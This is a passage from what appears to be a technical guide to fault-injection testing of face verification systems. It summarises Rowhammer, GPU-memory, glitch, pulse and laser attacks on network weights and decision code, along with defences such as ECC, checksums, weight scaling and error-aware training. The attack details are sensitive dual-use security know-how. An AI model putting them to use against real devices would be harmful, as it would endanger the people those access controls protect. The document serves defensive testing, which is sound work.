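Tests that use a trigger patch also need a baseline, because a well-designed patch can fool an undamaged network. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that, on one memory module, their attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20 succeeded on 95% of images with the trigger. The same patch succeeded on 62% without any flipped bits. For the 32-bit floating-point version, the rates were 90% with flipped bits and 49% without. Testers should therefore try the trigger on sound hardware first and attribute only the increase to the fault.

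A face verifier has no list of classes, so the tester has to restate these aims. General collapse means the system accepts or rejects everybody. Misreading one class becomes failing to recognise one person, or treating two people as the same. A hidden trigger might be a sticker or a pair of glasses that makes the wearer match somebody else's template. The patch in *ROBBIN* covered about a tenth of the image. A border officer would notice a patch that large on a traveller's face, but a door reader may be unattended.

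### What the attacker has to know and control

The early attacks assumed a well-informed attacker. In *T-BFA*, the attacker can read the network's weights, calculate how each weight affects the errors, and use some of the test images, but has no access to the training data. The search also assumes the attacker can flip any bit in the weights.

An attacker using Rowhammer can't flip any bit they choose. Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge that leaks away and needs regular refreshing. Repeatedly accessing one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. Only a few cells are weak enough for this to happen, and their positions differ from chip to chip. The attacker has to find these cells and then get the operating system to place the weights they want to change in them.

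Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, calculate how much this matters. Suppose the attacker has examined $m$ pages of memory (blocks of 4 KiB), and each cell is weak with probability $p$. An attack that needs $r$ exact bits, each on a different page, has $m/r$ candidate places for each bit. The chance that every bit can land is

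$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^{m/r}\right)^r.$$

In measurements on 40 modules of DDR4, a common type of main memory, between 0.11 and 2,065 bits per million flipped, with a median of 33. At the median rate and with 1 GiB of examined memory ($m = 262{,}144$), an attacker who needs to flip one exact bit is almost certain to find a place for it, but one who needs to flip 13 has about one chance in 12,000 of finding places for them all. Attackers can improve these odds by searching only among the bits that the chip can flip, but the count of 13 alone greatly understates the difficulty.

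In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger by flipping one bit of a floating-point weight. On average, 99.6% of images with the trigger were classified as the attacker intended, while accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.06%.

When Roy and colleagues repeated the attack on real memory, using three DDR4 modules, hammering also flipped other weak bits nearby. In a floating-point network, one unwanted flip in an exponent can do more harm than the planned flip. The attack worked well on ResNet-20 with the module that had the fewest weak pages, but less well on the other combinations of network and module. All the results in the table are for CIFAR-10.

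| Network | Normal accuracy | Pages with weak cells | Trigger success | Accuracy after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 90.2% | 36.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.2% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| VGG-16 | 93.3% | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| VGG-16 | 93.3% | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16 | 93.3% | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

Roy and colleagues' own attack starts from a map of the weak cells in the target's memory and accounts for every bit flip that hammering will cause, including unwanted ones. It reached about 90% trigger success on all three modules and kept accuracy above 83%. They compared a rival method with their own under conditions they chose, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution. But the unwanted flips are a physical effect that any Rowhammer test has to include.

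Reloading the weights removes these flips, so restarting the computer would also erase the evidence of an attack.

Wang, Roy and Fei extended the attack to a computer whose processor and built-in graphics unit share memory. A program on the processor corrupted the weights, which the graphics unit then used. Averaged across three networks, each in two number formats, the trigger worked on 88.9% of images and accuracy on normal images was 86.3%. Phones also share memory this way, but the experiment used one Intel desktop computer.

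The attacking program must run on the same machine as the victim's program, read the model file, and pause the victim's program twice at the right moments. Operating systems normally let one program pause another only if both belong to the same user or the first has administrator rights. On a door reader that runs a single sealed program, an attacker would have to break in before doing any of this.

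### When the weights are secret

Keeping the weights secret makes a precise attack harder, but it doesn't prevent a collapse in accuracy. Abumandour and colleagues attacked networks knowing only their architecture, meaning the types and sizes of the layers. They exploited the fact that an "8-bit" network usually keeps a few small sets of numbers, including the layers' biases, in a wider format.

Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit integer bias with a step of 0.0002 changes the bias by about 430,000, while a flip changes the 8-bit weight in the earlier example by at most 1.28. The layer then clips its output to the 8-bit range, so one channel stays at its limit for every image. In six small image and speech networks, the average squared change in the output was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a random flip in a typical set of biases as for one in a typical set of weights.

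Random tests rarely reveal this weakness because the 8-bit values hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored bits. After 64 random flips, the median accuracy of five of the six networks had hardly changed. Random flips placed only in the wider values reduced each of the ten networks tested, including four language models, to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed 24 flips or fewer.

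Those figures assume that every flip succeeds. On a real desktop computer, the median attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.9% to 9.3% and ResNet-50's from 96.1% to 21.6%. The accuracy of a small network that decides whether a photograph contains a person fell from 85.4% to 52.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Continued training didn't reliably repair the damage. When the researchers kept training ResNet-50 while flipping up to four bits in each round, 44% of runs still ended with accuracy no better than guessing.

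These results matter for face verification because a corrupted bias can make strangers match, as in the earlier invented example. A tester should therefore sample the biases separately.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Which flips it needs | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Bit-Flip Attack* | Weights and some sample images | A list of exact bits | Collapse |
| *T-BFA* | Weights and some test images | A list of exact bits | One class misread |
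| Li, Meng and colleagues | Weights | One exact bit | Hidden trigger |
| Roy and colleagues | Weights and a map of weak memory cells | All the flips on selected pages | Hidden trigger |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Architecture only | Any bits in a few small sets of numbers | Collapse |

Tests of a product built on a public model, like the exam software Examplify, should assume the best-informed attacker, who knows the model's weights. A company with a private model can put more emphasis on the attack that requires only the architecture, but the weights could still leak through an employee or a stolen device.

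### Graphics card memory

Servers often run neural networks on graphics cards, which have their own memory. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that Rowhammer also works on this memory. Their attack, GPUHammer, lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% on an Nvidia RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks* reported that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off and that the attack stopped working once it was on. Nvidia advised customers to switch ECC on.

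In April 2026, a team at the same university announced GPUBreach, an attack that corrupts the tables controlling which program may use which part of the graphics card's memory. An ordinary program could then read and change other programs' data and take over the whole computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* reports that the attack reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to zero, and that ECC may miss errors involving several bits.

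An attacker can do this without changing the weights. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) says that GPUBreach can manipulate models through cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. A checksum of the weights will not detect errors in the arithmetic code.

In August 2026, the Toronto group published GPUThor, an attack that works with ECC switched on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The researchers say that only new hardware can fix the problem, not a software patch. CyberInsider (2026) reports that GPUThor can cause up to 23,500 times as many flips as the first attack on graphics memory. An increase that large can overwhelm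 ECC. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) points out that Nvidia had by then been recommending ECC as the defence for a year.

None of these accuracy figures comes from a test on faces, and for a face classifier the loss of accuracy may be the lesser danger. Someone with full control of the computer can lower the threshold, replace a template or simply report a match, however robust the network is. For an attack like GPUThor, a tester should therefore ask who can run programs on the machine. If the face classifier shares one of these four cards with untrusted users, having ECC switched on no longer justifies skipping the test.

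### Glitches, pulses and lasers

An attacker who can hold a device or stand next to it can cause faults without running a program on it. One method is a glitch, a brief disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock signal that times a circuit's steps. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil can disturb one part of a chip through its packaging. A laser is more precise but usually requires opening the chip.

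*Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which a clock glitch made an accelerator on a reconfigurable chip (FPGA) misclassify images. It also cites tests on similar accelerators in which accuracy began to fall only after the supply voltage dropped by at least 25%.

Experiments in one study made a microcontroller skip a single instruction while running an 8-bit network that sorted Fashion-MNIST pictures into ten kinds of clothing. The network's first layer applied 32 filters one after another, and skipping the right instruction ended the loop early, so the chip never computed the remaining filters. In simulation, stopping around the 17th filter had little effect, with accuracy between 75% and 82% on five sets of 100 pictures. Stopping near the start made the network no more accurate than guessing. Electromagnetic pulses on the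 real chip gave nearly the same results, although some pulses missed and others crashed the board. A laser pulse at the first filter also reduced accuracy to about 10%.

These attacks need preparation. Electromagnetic pulses worked on only about one eight-hundredth of the chip's surface, and they had to arrive during the right instruction. An attacker can buy the same model of door reader and practise on it at home, so testers shouldn't assume that the attacker has to find the right position and timing during the attack itself.

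Instruction skips can also bypass the network. At the end of a face comparison, a few instructions compare the score with the threshold and determine whether the door opens. If the program opens the door unless an instruction branches to the rejection code, skipping that instruction lets anyone in, however accurate the embedding is. A skip could also leave the previous visitor's embedding in memory, and the system would then compare the wrong person's embedding with the template. A test of a door reader should include the decision code as well as the network.

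In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared how well network weights stored in different number formats withstand electromagnetic pulses. They loaded up to 4 MB of a network's weights at a time into a separate memory chip, fired one pulse, and read the weights back. They then ran the damaged network on a PC and measured its accuracy on 4,096 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the accuracy when the pulse struck weights from the early, middle or late part of the network.

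| Network and format | Normal accuracy | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
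| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The floating-point ResNets, which the table leaves out, all fell to nearly chance accuracy. Integer networks did better, even though 4 MB holds four times as many 8-bit weights as 32-bit ones, so each pulse reached a larger share of the network. The 16-bit VGG-11 did well partly because the last piece of that network was only 1.4 MB. Every format failed when the pulse struck the early layers, so using integers would not stop an attacker who can time or aim the pulse well.

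Some of the integers' advantage may come from this particular memory chip. Breier and colleagues attribute this advantage to the limited range of integers, which prevents enormous values. But the pulse also tended to set whole bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. Such bytes produce NaNs or huge numbers in floating point, but in signed 8-bit integers they mean −1 and −2, which are close to the small values that most weights already have. If the pulse set bytes to 10000000 on another chip, the affected weights would become −128, which might do much more damage. A tester should check how the pulse affects the product's own memory before relying on this ranking.

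### Attacks on chosen faces

Li, Meng and colleagues tested the one-flip attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in a hundred classes), traffic signs and ImageNet. All four are closed-set tasks, which have no false match rate (FMR). Li, Meng and colleagues didn't test face recognition, though some press coverage named it as a target of the attack.

The closest result on faces, in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, came from editing weights directly rather than from a hardware fault. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir changed the weights in the last layer of a FaceNet network, as someone might do before uploading an altered model to a public website. The edited network failed only on people they had chosen, and it failed on ordinary photographs of those people even if they wore no trigger.

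In this network, an embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and the arrows for one person's photographs all point in roughly the same direction. If an edit flattens the space along that direction, it removes what those photographs have in common. The remaining differences, such as pose and lighting, point in unrelated directions, so the photographs no longer match one another. Most other people's arrows are at a large angle to the flattened direction, so they hardly change. To make two people match, an attacker can instead flatten the direction in which their arrows differ.

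| Edit | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Hide one of ten celebrities | Two photographs of that person failed to match 97.02% to 98.31% of the time |
| Merge Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson | Photographs of the two matched 98.47% of the time |
| Hide all ten celebrities in one network | Success for each fell by no more than 1.01% |
| Effect on other people | Accuracy usually fell by less than 0.05% |

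In verification terms, the false non-match rate (FNMR) for a hidden person rose to about 97% or 98%, while the overall FNMR hardly changed. The false match rate (FMR) for the merged pair was over 98%. Error rates on a test set that doesn't include the chosen people would show almost no change, and only the attacker knows who those people are. Zehavi and colleagues describe the edit as resembling fine-tuning, the ordinary practice of retraining a network's last layers for a new task, so someone who notices that the last layer has changed could easily mistake the edit for fine-tuning.

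Checking new photographs against old templates would reveal a badly corrupted bias but might miss this edit, because most people's embeddings barely change and still match. Only the hidden person would be rejected, and the operator might assume that their photograph was poor.

It isn't clear that Rowhammer could reproduce this. Flattening one direction alters most of the weights in the last layer. If that layer had 1,000 inputs for its 512 outputs, it would contain 512,000 weights, while the largest attack by Wang, Roy and Fei flipped 1,701 bits. A few well-chosen flips might have a similar but rougher effect on the recognition of one person. The attack that made a classifier misread hens makes that plausible, but that classifier had a fixed list of answers. As Zehavi and colleagues note, most attacks aimed at face recognition also target such classifiers.

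A tester can check this possibility directly by choosing a few enrolled people in advance and searching for bit flips that raise the FNMR for one of them, or the FMR between two of them, at the product's own threshold. The search should run on a copy of the network and flip only bits that could flip in the product's memory. The report should give the number of flips and the error rates for both the chosen people and everyone else. If the search finds nothing, the tester has learned only that this search failed for those people.

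## Choosing protections and checking that they work

No single protection covers every hardware fault. Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs a flipped bit in memory but does not correct wrong products from a faulty multiplier. Running the network twice exposes a brief disturbance, but if a stored weight is wrong, both runs give the same wrong answer. A developer therefore has to start by working out which faults are likely in the product.

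The measurements below come from general images and text, not faces. They show how each protection works and roughly how much overhead it adds, but not how much it would lower the false match rate (FMR) or false non-match rate (FNMR).

### Protecting the memory

The usual form of ECC adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. Each check bit stores the parity of a particular group of bits. Each possible single flip makes a different combination of parity checks fail, which identifies the wrong bit so that the memory can correct it. ECC detects two flips in one 64-bit word but can't correct them, and it may miss three or more.

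ECC works well against particle strikes, which are rare and usually leave one wrong bit in a word. It works badly at very low voltage, where more words contain multiple errors. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* that when 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two errors. At the VC707 board's bit error rate of 0.07%, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. But the smallest FaceNet with 8-bit weights fills about 540,000 words, so roughly 500 would still have errors that ECC can't repair.

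Stronger codes need more check bits, and some developers save space by storing them in the weights themselves. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* describes a code for 8-bit weights that corrects up to two flipped bits in each 64-bit word. Most weights are smaller than 0.5, so two of their high bits carry no information, and the code puts its check bits there. If 1% of bits were flipped, about 2.7% of words would have three or more errors, which is more than the code can correct.

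ECC is not a complete defence against Rowhammer either, since the GPUThor attack of August 2026 works with ECC switched on.

For floating-point weights, the protection with the lowest overhead takes no extra memory. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so the software can set that bit to 0 whenever it reads a weight. This undoes the most damaging bit flip. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* reports only two weights outside that range in four common ImageNet classifiers. The developer of a face classifier should check every weight, bias and normalisation constant first, because the method would corrupt any value with a magnitude of 2 or more. The parity scheme for triplet networks also mainly protects the exponent.

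One-bit weights have no exponent to protect, so Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, look for the most sensitive weights instead. They estimate how much the network's error $L$ would change if a weight $w$ of size $\alpha$ flipped:

$$|\Delta L| \approx 2\alpha\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|.$$

The method then reorders the rows and columns of the weight tables in matching pairs, which leaves the network's output unchanged. This puts the most sensitive weights at the front, so the memory doesn't have to store a list of their positions.

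Gao and colleagues tested this on two language models that classify text, with 10% of the stored bits wrong. In one model, protecting about 10% of the weights took 15% more memory and worked about as well as protecting all of them with a standard error-correcting code, which took 75% more. Keeping three copies of every weight takes 200% more. A face recognition network would need its own ranking of weights, based on changes in similarity scores near the threshold.

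Encoding makes every weight harder to change. In ordinary 4-bit storage, flipping one bit turns 5 into −3. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) replaces each value with a longer codeword, so that turning 5 into −3 takes seven flips. On classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, published attacks needed on average up to 7.6 times as many flips with 4-bit weights and up to 12.4 times as many with 8-bit weights. The method requires no retraining and keeps the network's accuracy, but the weights take 50% to 125% more memory. It also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the program that decodes the weights.

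### Limiting and scaling the values

Activation limits reduce the damage after a wrong value has entered the network. The developer runs images through the network without faults and records each layer's normal range, and the product then clips any value outside that range. In tests by Esposito and colleagues, one such method doubled MobileNetV2's accuracy when arithmetic units were faulty, though the best method changed with the level of fault injection.

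Limiting layer outputs is much less effective in 8-bit networks. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a check that raises an alarm when a layer's output exceeds its normal range by more than 10%. In 8-bit classifiers, it caught only 3% to 13% of the random faults that changed the predicted class, because most of the wrong values were still within the normal range. Clipping at the same limits would leave those values unchanged.

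Weight scaling makes the flips themselves smaller. Before storing a layer's weights, the software multiplies them all by a constant $c$, and after reading them it divides by $c$. In an 8-bit format that covers −2 to 2, flipping the bit worth 1 changes a stored weight by 1, however small the weight is. If the layer's largest weight is 0.4, the method uses

$$c = \frac{1.97}{0.4} \approx 4.9,$$

and the same flip changes the weight by only about 0.2 after the division.

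*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* tested weight scaling on ImageNet with one stored bit in 10,000 wrong. An 8-bit ResNet-50 reached 68.8% accuracy when the largest weight in each layer was 1.97, compared with 14.4% when it was 1. In 32-bit floating point, with one bit in 1,000 wrong, the corresponding accuracies were 53.8% and 4.8%, but that test assumed the top exponent bit never flips.

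Many products would gain little from weight scaling, because in an 8-bit network with a separate scale factor for each layer, the largest weight is already at the edge of the range.

The method requires one division per weight. A ReLU network can instead divide once at the output, but rounding then lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. A face network that scales its embedding to length 1 might not need that division either, because the scaling cancels any factor common to the whole embedding.

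### Training with random bit errors

The training method in *MATIC* compensated for the faulty cells of one chip. Stutz and colleagues instead train a network to tolerate errors on any chip, by flipping a new random set of bits at every training step. Each step works as follows:

1. Clip every weight to the range from $-w_{\max}$ to $w_{\max}$, for example ±0.1.
2. Quantise the weights, meaning convert them to integers. If a layer's weights run from $q_{\min}$ to $q_{\max}$, the 8-bit integer $v$ for a weight $w$ is

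$$v = \text{round}\left(127\left(2\,\frac{w-q_{\min}}{q_{\max}-q_{\min}}-1\right)\right)+127.$$

3. Convert the integers back to weights $w_q$, run a batch of training images and calculate how the error $J$ depends on each weight.
4. Flip each bit of the integers with probability $p$, convert them back to damaged weights $\tilde{w}_q$, and repeat the calculation on the same images.
5. Correct the original full-precision weights using both results:

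$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\alpha\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_q}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial \tilde{w}_q}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

The flips begin only after the network has learned a little, because errors from the start can prevent it from learning. The fault-free calculation in step 3 keeps training stable and protects accuracy on hardware without faults.

The details of quantisation affect accuracy under faults far more than fault-free accuracy, so a developer who compared only fault-free accuracy would miss most of the difference. On CIFAR-10, every 8-bit version tested had a fault-free accuracy of 95.4% to 95.7%. With 0.5% of bits wrong, accuracy was 9.3% when all layers shared one quantisation range and 75.2% when each layer had its own. The formula above, which also uses unsigned integers and proper rounding, raised it to 88.7%.

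Clipping weights during training works because it makes the network rely less on each weight. Training rewards confident answers, and a network with small weights can give them only by combining many weights. Shrinking all the weights would not help by itself, because the errors would shrink in the same proportion.

The researchers tested the finished network with 50 random error patterns not used in training. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10.

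| Method | No wrong bits | 0.5% wrong | 1% wrong | 1.5% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improved quantisation, 8-bit | 95.68% | 88.72% | 67.95% | 31.35% |
| With clipping at ±0.1 | 95.18% | 93.05% | 91.07% | 87.78% |
| With clipping and training at 1% wrong bits | 95.10% | 93.64% | 92.59% | 91.35% |
| The same, 4-bit | 94.61% | 92.96% | 91.66% | 90.23% |

Clipping provides most of the gain when up to 1% of bits are wrong, and it adds almost no overhead. Training with bit errors provides further gain at higher error rates. It roughly doubles the calculations needed for training but adds none when the classifier is in use.

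Testing on error patterns not used in training is essential, because a network trained on one fixed pattern with 2.5% wrong bits had 92.59% accuracy on that pattern and 38.41% on others at the same rate. The networks trained on random patterns also worked with error maps from two real chips. Accuracy was 90.63% on the first chip, with about 2.75% wrong bits, and 91.00% on the second, with about 1.08%, although the second chip's errors ran along columns and were mostly flips from 0 to 1.

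In later work, Stutz and colleagues trained networks to withstand deliberately chosen bit flips. The best network kept about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after up to 320 of these flips. Without such training, they could reduce a network's accuracy to chance.

Clipping may help face networks less. When Stutz and colleagues trained a clipped classifier to be only 90% confident, its accuracy with 1% of bits wrong was 70.60%, compared with 86.92% without that limit. FaceNet's triplet training similarly stops moving two people's embeddings apart once they are far enough from each other, so the network may not learn to rely on as many weights. Retraining also changes every embedding, so a product already in use would need new templates for all its users.

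### Checks at run time

The software can compute a checksum from the correct weights, repeat the calculation at intervals and reload the weights if the results differ. Velčický and colleagues describe two published versions of this method for ResNet-18. RADAR uses a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. It detects 96.1% of attacks and adds less than 1% to the computation. HASHTAG compares hashes, which are longer checksums. It reportedly detects all attacks and adds 0.01% to the computation.

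An attacker who can flip bits in RADAR's stored checksum can defeat RADAR with one extra flip, so the checksum should be kept in memory that the attacker can't change. A checksum can cover the biases, templates and threshold as well as the weights, but it can't detect errors in arithmetic.

Running a stored test image also checks the arithmetic. In *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (2021), Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues saved a network's 1,000 outputs for one ImageNet photograph, then ran the photograph again later and looked for any difference in the outputs. This check never raised a false alarm. In three classifiers, it detected 64% to 84% of single random faults in the weights or biases, and nearly all cases with ten faults.

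It also caught nearly every fault that changed the predicted class, but the researchers judged the class on the same photograph they used for the check. A fault could leave that photograph's outputs unchanged and still change the outputs for another. Running the check with every image doubles the computing time, so it makes more sense to run it at intervals, but then it can only catch faults that last.

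Köylü and colleagues also tried a check that counts the active neurons in each layer and raises an alarm if their share is unusual. It added less than 2% to the running time. They report coverage above 96%, but that figure counts undetected faults that did no harm as covered. In tests that injected a single fault into AlexNet, the check caught only about half of the faults that changed the predicted class.

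In *DeepDyve*, a small second network checks the main one by also classifying every image. If they disagree on the class, the system runs the main network again and accepts the result of the rerun. The table shows how many of the harmful random faults this caught in 8-bit classifiers.

| Images | Harmful faults caught | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 9.1% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 2.6% |
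| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 83.0% | 36.8% |

Harder tasks need more second runs because the small network disagrees with the larger one more often, even on sound hardware. Li, Li and colleagues assume that the fault has gone by the second run. If a stored weight is wrong, the second run repeats the error, so the system should reload the weights first. For face recognition, the small network would also need its own templates.

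### What formal verification can prove

Fault injection tests a sample of faults, so it can miss a harmful one. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every fault within stated limits. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool for classifiers with 4-bit to 8-bit weights. For a given input and all inputs that differ from it by no more than a set amount, the tool tries to prove that flipping up to four bits in any one weight or bias can't cause a wrong result.

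The tool replaces the weight with the range of values the flips could produce, then calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could reach. If the correct class must still have the largest output, the proof is complete. If the neurons' ranges are too wide to show this, an exact solver either completes the proof, finds a harmful flip or runs out of time.

One test network classified handwritten digits and had three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with about 100,000 weights in total. In 360 attempts, BFAVerifier completed 316 proofs, found a harmful flip 10 times and exceeded its one-hour limit 34 times. The largest network tested had 5,120 hidden neurons.

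The smallest FaceNet has about 43 times as many weights as that digit reader. A proof for a face verifier would also have to show that a similarity score stays on the same side of the threshold, which is a different problem. Even that proof would cover only bit flips in one weight on a small set of images, and would not establish the false match rate (FMR) for all travellers. For now, people testing face verifiers have to rely on fault injection.

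### Checks that a face system makes possible

A face system can test itself at intervals by running saved pairs of photographs, some known to match and some known not to. It raises an alarm if a decision, or preferably any bit of an embedding, differs from the golden run. It should compare the photographs with templates saved before the test as well as with each other, because a corrupted bias can affect the two comparisons in opposite ways.

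The system can also reject any score that isn't an ordinary number between −1 and 1. Before accepting anyone, it can compute the probe again and open the door only if both scores are above the threshold. If a device turns out to be faulty, the operator should replace the templates it made since its last clean self-test, which requires a record of where and when each person enrolled. If the law allows the operator to keep enrolment photographs, the new templates can be made from those, so people don't have to come back.

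| Measure | Catches | Misses | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known pairs at intervals | Lasting faults that affect many people | Brief faults, one damaged template | Study of a stored image on ImageNet classifiers; use with face pairs is an inference |
| Rejecting invalid scores | NaN and infinity | Wrong scores that look normal | Inference from the rules of floating-point arithmetic |
| Second computation before an accept | Brief faults during the first computation | A wrong stored weight, unless the system reloads it | Study of recomputation in classifiers; use before an accept is an inference |
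| Re-enrolment | Templates from faulty hardware | Faults that nobody has noticed | Inference |

A small set of known pairs is good at finding a general collapse and poor at finding anything narrower. Suppose the set has two photographs each of 20 people, which gives 20 matching pairs and, by pairing the people off, ten independent non-matching pairs. If a fault makes a share $f$ of strangers match, the chance of at least one false match in the test is

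$$1-(1-f)^{10}.$$

| Fault | Chance that the 20-person test shows a wrong decision |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone matches, or everyone is rejected | 100% |
| 1% of strangers match | 10% |
| One in 1,000 strangers match | 1% |
| One of 100,000 enrolled people is always rejected | 0.02% |

The last figure is the chance that the affected person is among the 20 people tested. Running the same pairs every night doesn't raise it, because the unaffected people keep matching normally.

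Comparing embeddings bit for bit finds many faults that don't change any decision in the test. It might expose an edit like the one that hid a chosen celebrity, if the edit slightly changed the other people's embeddings. It can't find a flipped bit in a template that the test never reads, but a checksum on each template would. Testing a rotating sample of 1,000 people a night would also eventually cover everyone, taking 100 days for 100,000 people.

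### A door reader and a cloud server

Suppose a door reader runs an 8-bit network the size of the smallest FaceNet at normal voltage, using memory without ECC. The reader runs for months without a restart, and anyone can walk up to it.

Its most useful protection is probably a checksum over the weights, biases, templates and threshold. In the earlier example, one dangerous flip every ten years, lasting three and a half days, raised the total FMR to about 960 times the natural rate. With a checksum every hour, the flip would last half an hour on average, and the total FMR would be about 6.7 times the natural rate. With a checksum every minute, the total would be only about 10% above the natural rate. Each check reads about 4.3 MB, which is far less work than running the network.

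Repeating the computation before each accept is worthwhile here because an attacker with an electromagnetic coil would have to succeed twice. It would bring little benefit against accidental brief faults, because rare ones hardly affect the total FMR. The program should also repeat the comparison with the threshold and keep the door shut by default. Comparing known pairs every night would check the arithmetic. Training with bit errors would be hard to justify unless the manufacturer planned to lower the memory voltage.

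A shared cloud server usually has ECC, so stray bit flips are a smaller concern, but other customers run programs on the same machine and may attack it. The operator should keep ECC on and avoid sharing the graphics cards that GPUThor can attack. A checksum would not protect against an attacker who controls the whole computer.

Defective processors are the other main risk. The Google and Alibaba figures suggest that in a fleet of 1,000 servers with one processor each, at most about one processor silently corrupts data. Known pairs would quickly expose a processor that fails constantly. But the median bad processor at Google made one error in 51 days of checking, so an hour of tests each night would take more than three years on average to catch one error from such a processor.

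Repeating accepted comparisons on a second machine would catch most of these errors as they happen, but it nearly doubles the computation if most users are genuine. That may be reasonable for approving payments, but not for a service where a false match does little harm, because these errors are rare and add very little to the natural error rate.

| Protection | Door reader | Shared cloud server |
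| --- | --- | --- |
| ECC | Choose it in a new design if the cost allows | Keep it on |
| Checksum over weights, biases, templates and threshold | Every minute | After loading and at intervals |
| Rejecting invalid scores | Yes | Yes |
| Known pairs, compared bit for bit | Every night | Every night on every machine |
| Second computation before an accept | On the same device | On another machine, where a false match is costly |
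| Activation limits | Little benefit with 8-bit weights | Worth testing with floating point |
| Separate hardware | Already separate | For graphics cards open to attack |

These choices are based on the physical causes of faults and on studies of other networks, so only a new round of fault injection on the product can show whether they work there.

### Repeating the injection tests

1. Measure the natural FMR and FNMR again, and make a new golden run. Clipping, retraining or a new number format can change the scores even without a fault.
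2. Repeat the original faults with the same random seeds, so that each result has a direct comparison. Then add new faults, in case the developer has tuned the protection to the old ones.
3. Inject faults into the protection itself, including the check bits, the stored checksums, the activation limits and the code that responds to an alarm.
4. Record whether the system corrected each fault, stopped with an alarm or made a wrong decision, and how long the fault lasted before detection. Count false alarms in fault-free runs separately.
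5. Repeat a smaller sample at another level of injection, such as machine instructions as well as software.

How precisely a test can measure a protection's miss rate depends on how many harmful faults it includes. If 2% of random flips change a decision in the unprotected system, 15,000 injections should include about 300 harmful ones. If the protection stops all 300, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of harmful faults of that kind. Counting the 14,700 harmless injections as successes would make almost any protection look excellent, because even the unprotected system would score about 98%.

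If the protection adds memory, the comparison also has to account for the extra bits. For deliberate attacks, the search for damaging bit flips has to start again with the protection in place, because an attacker would look for new ones. Repeating the old list of flips would show only that the protection stops one known attack.
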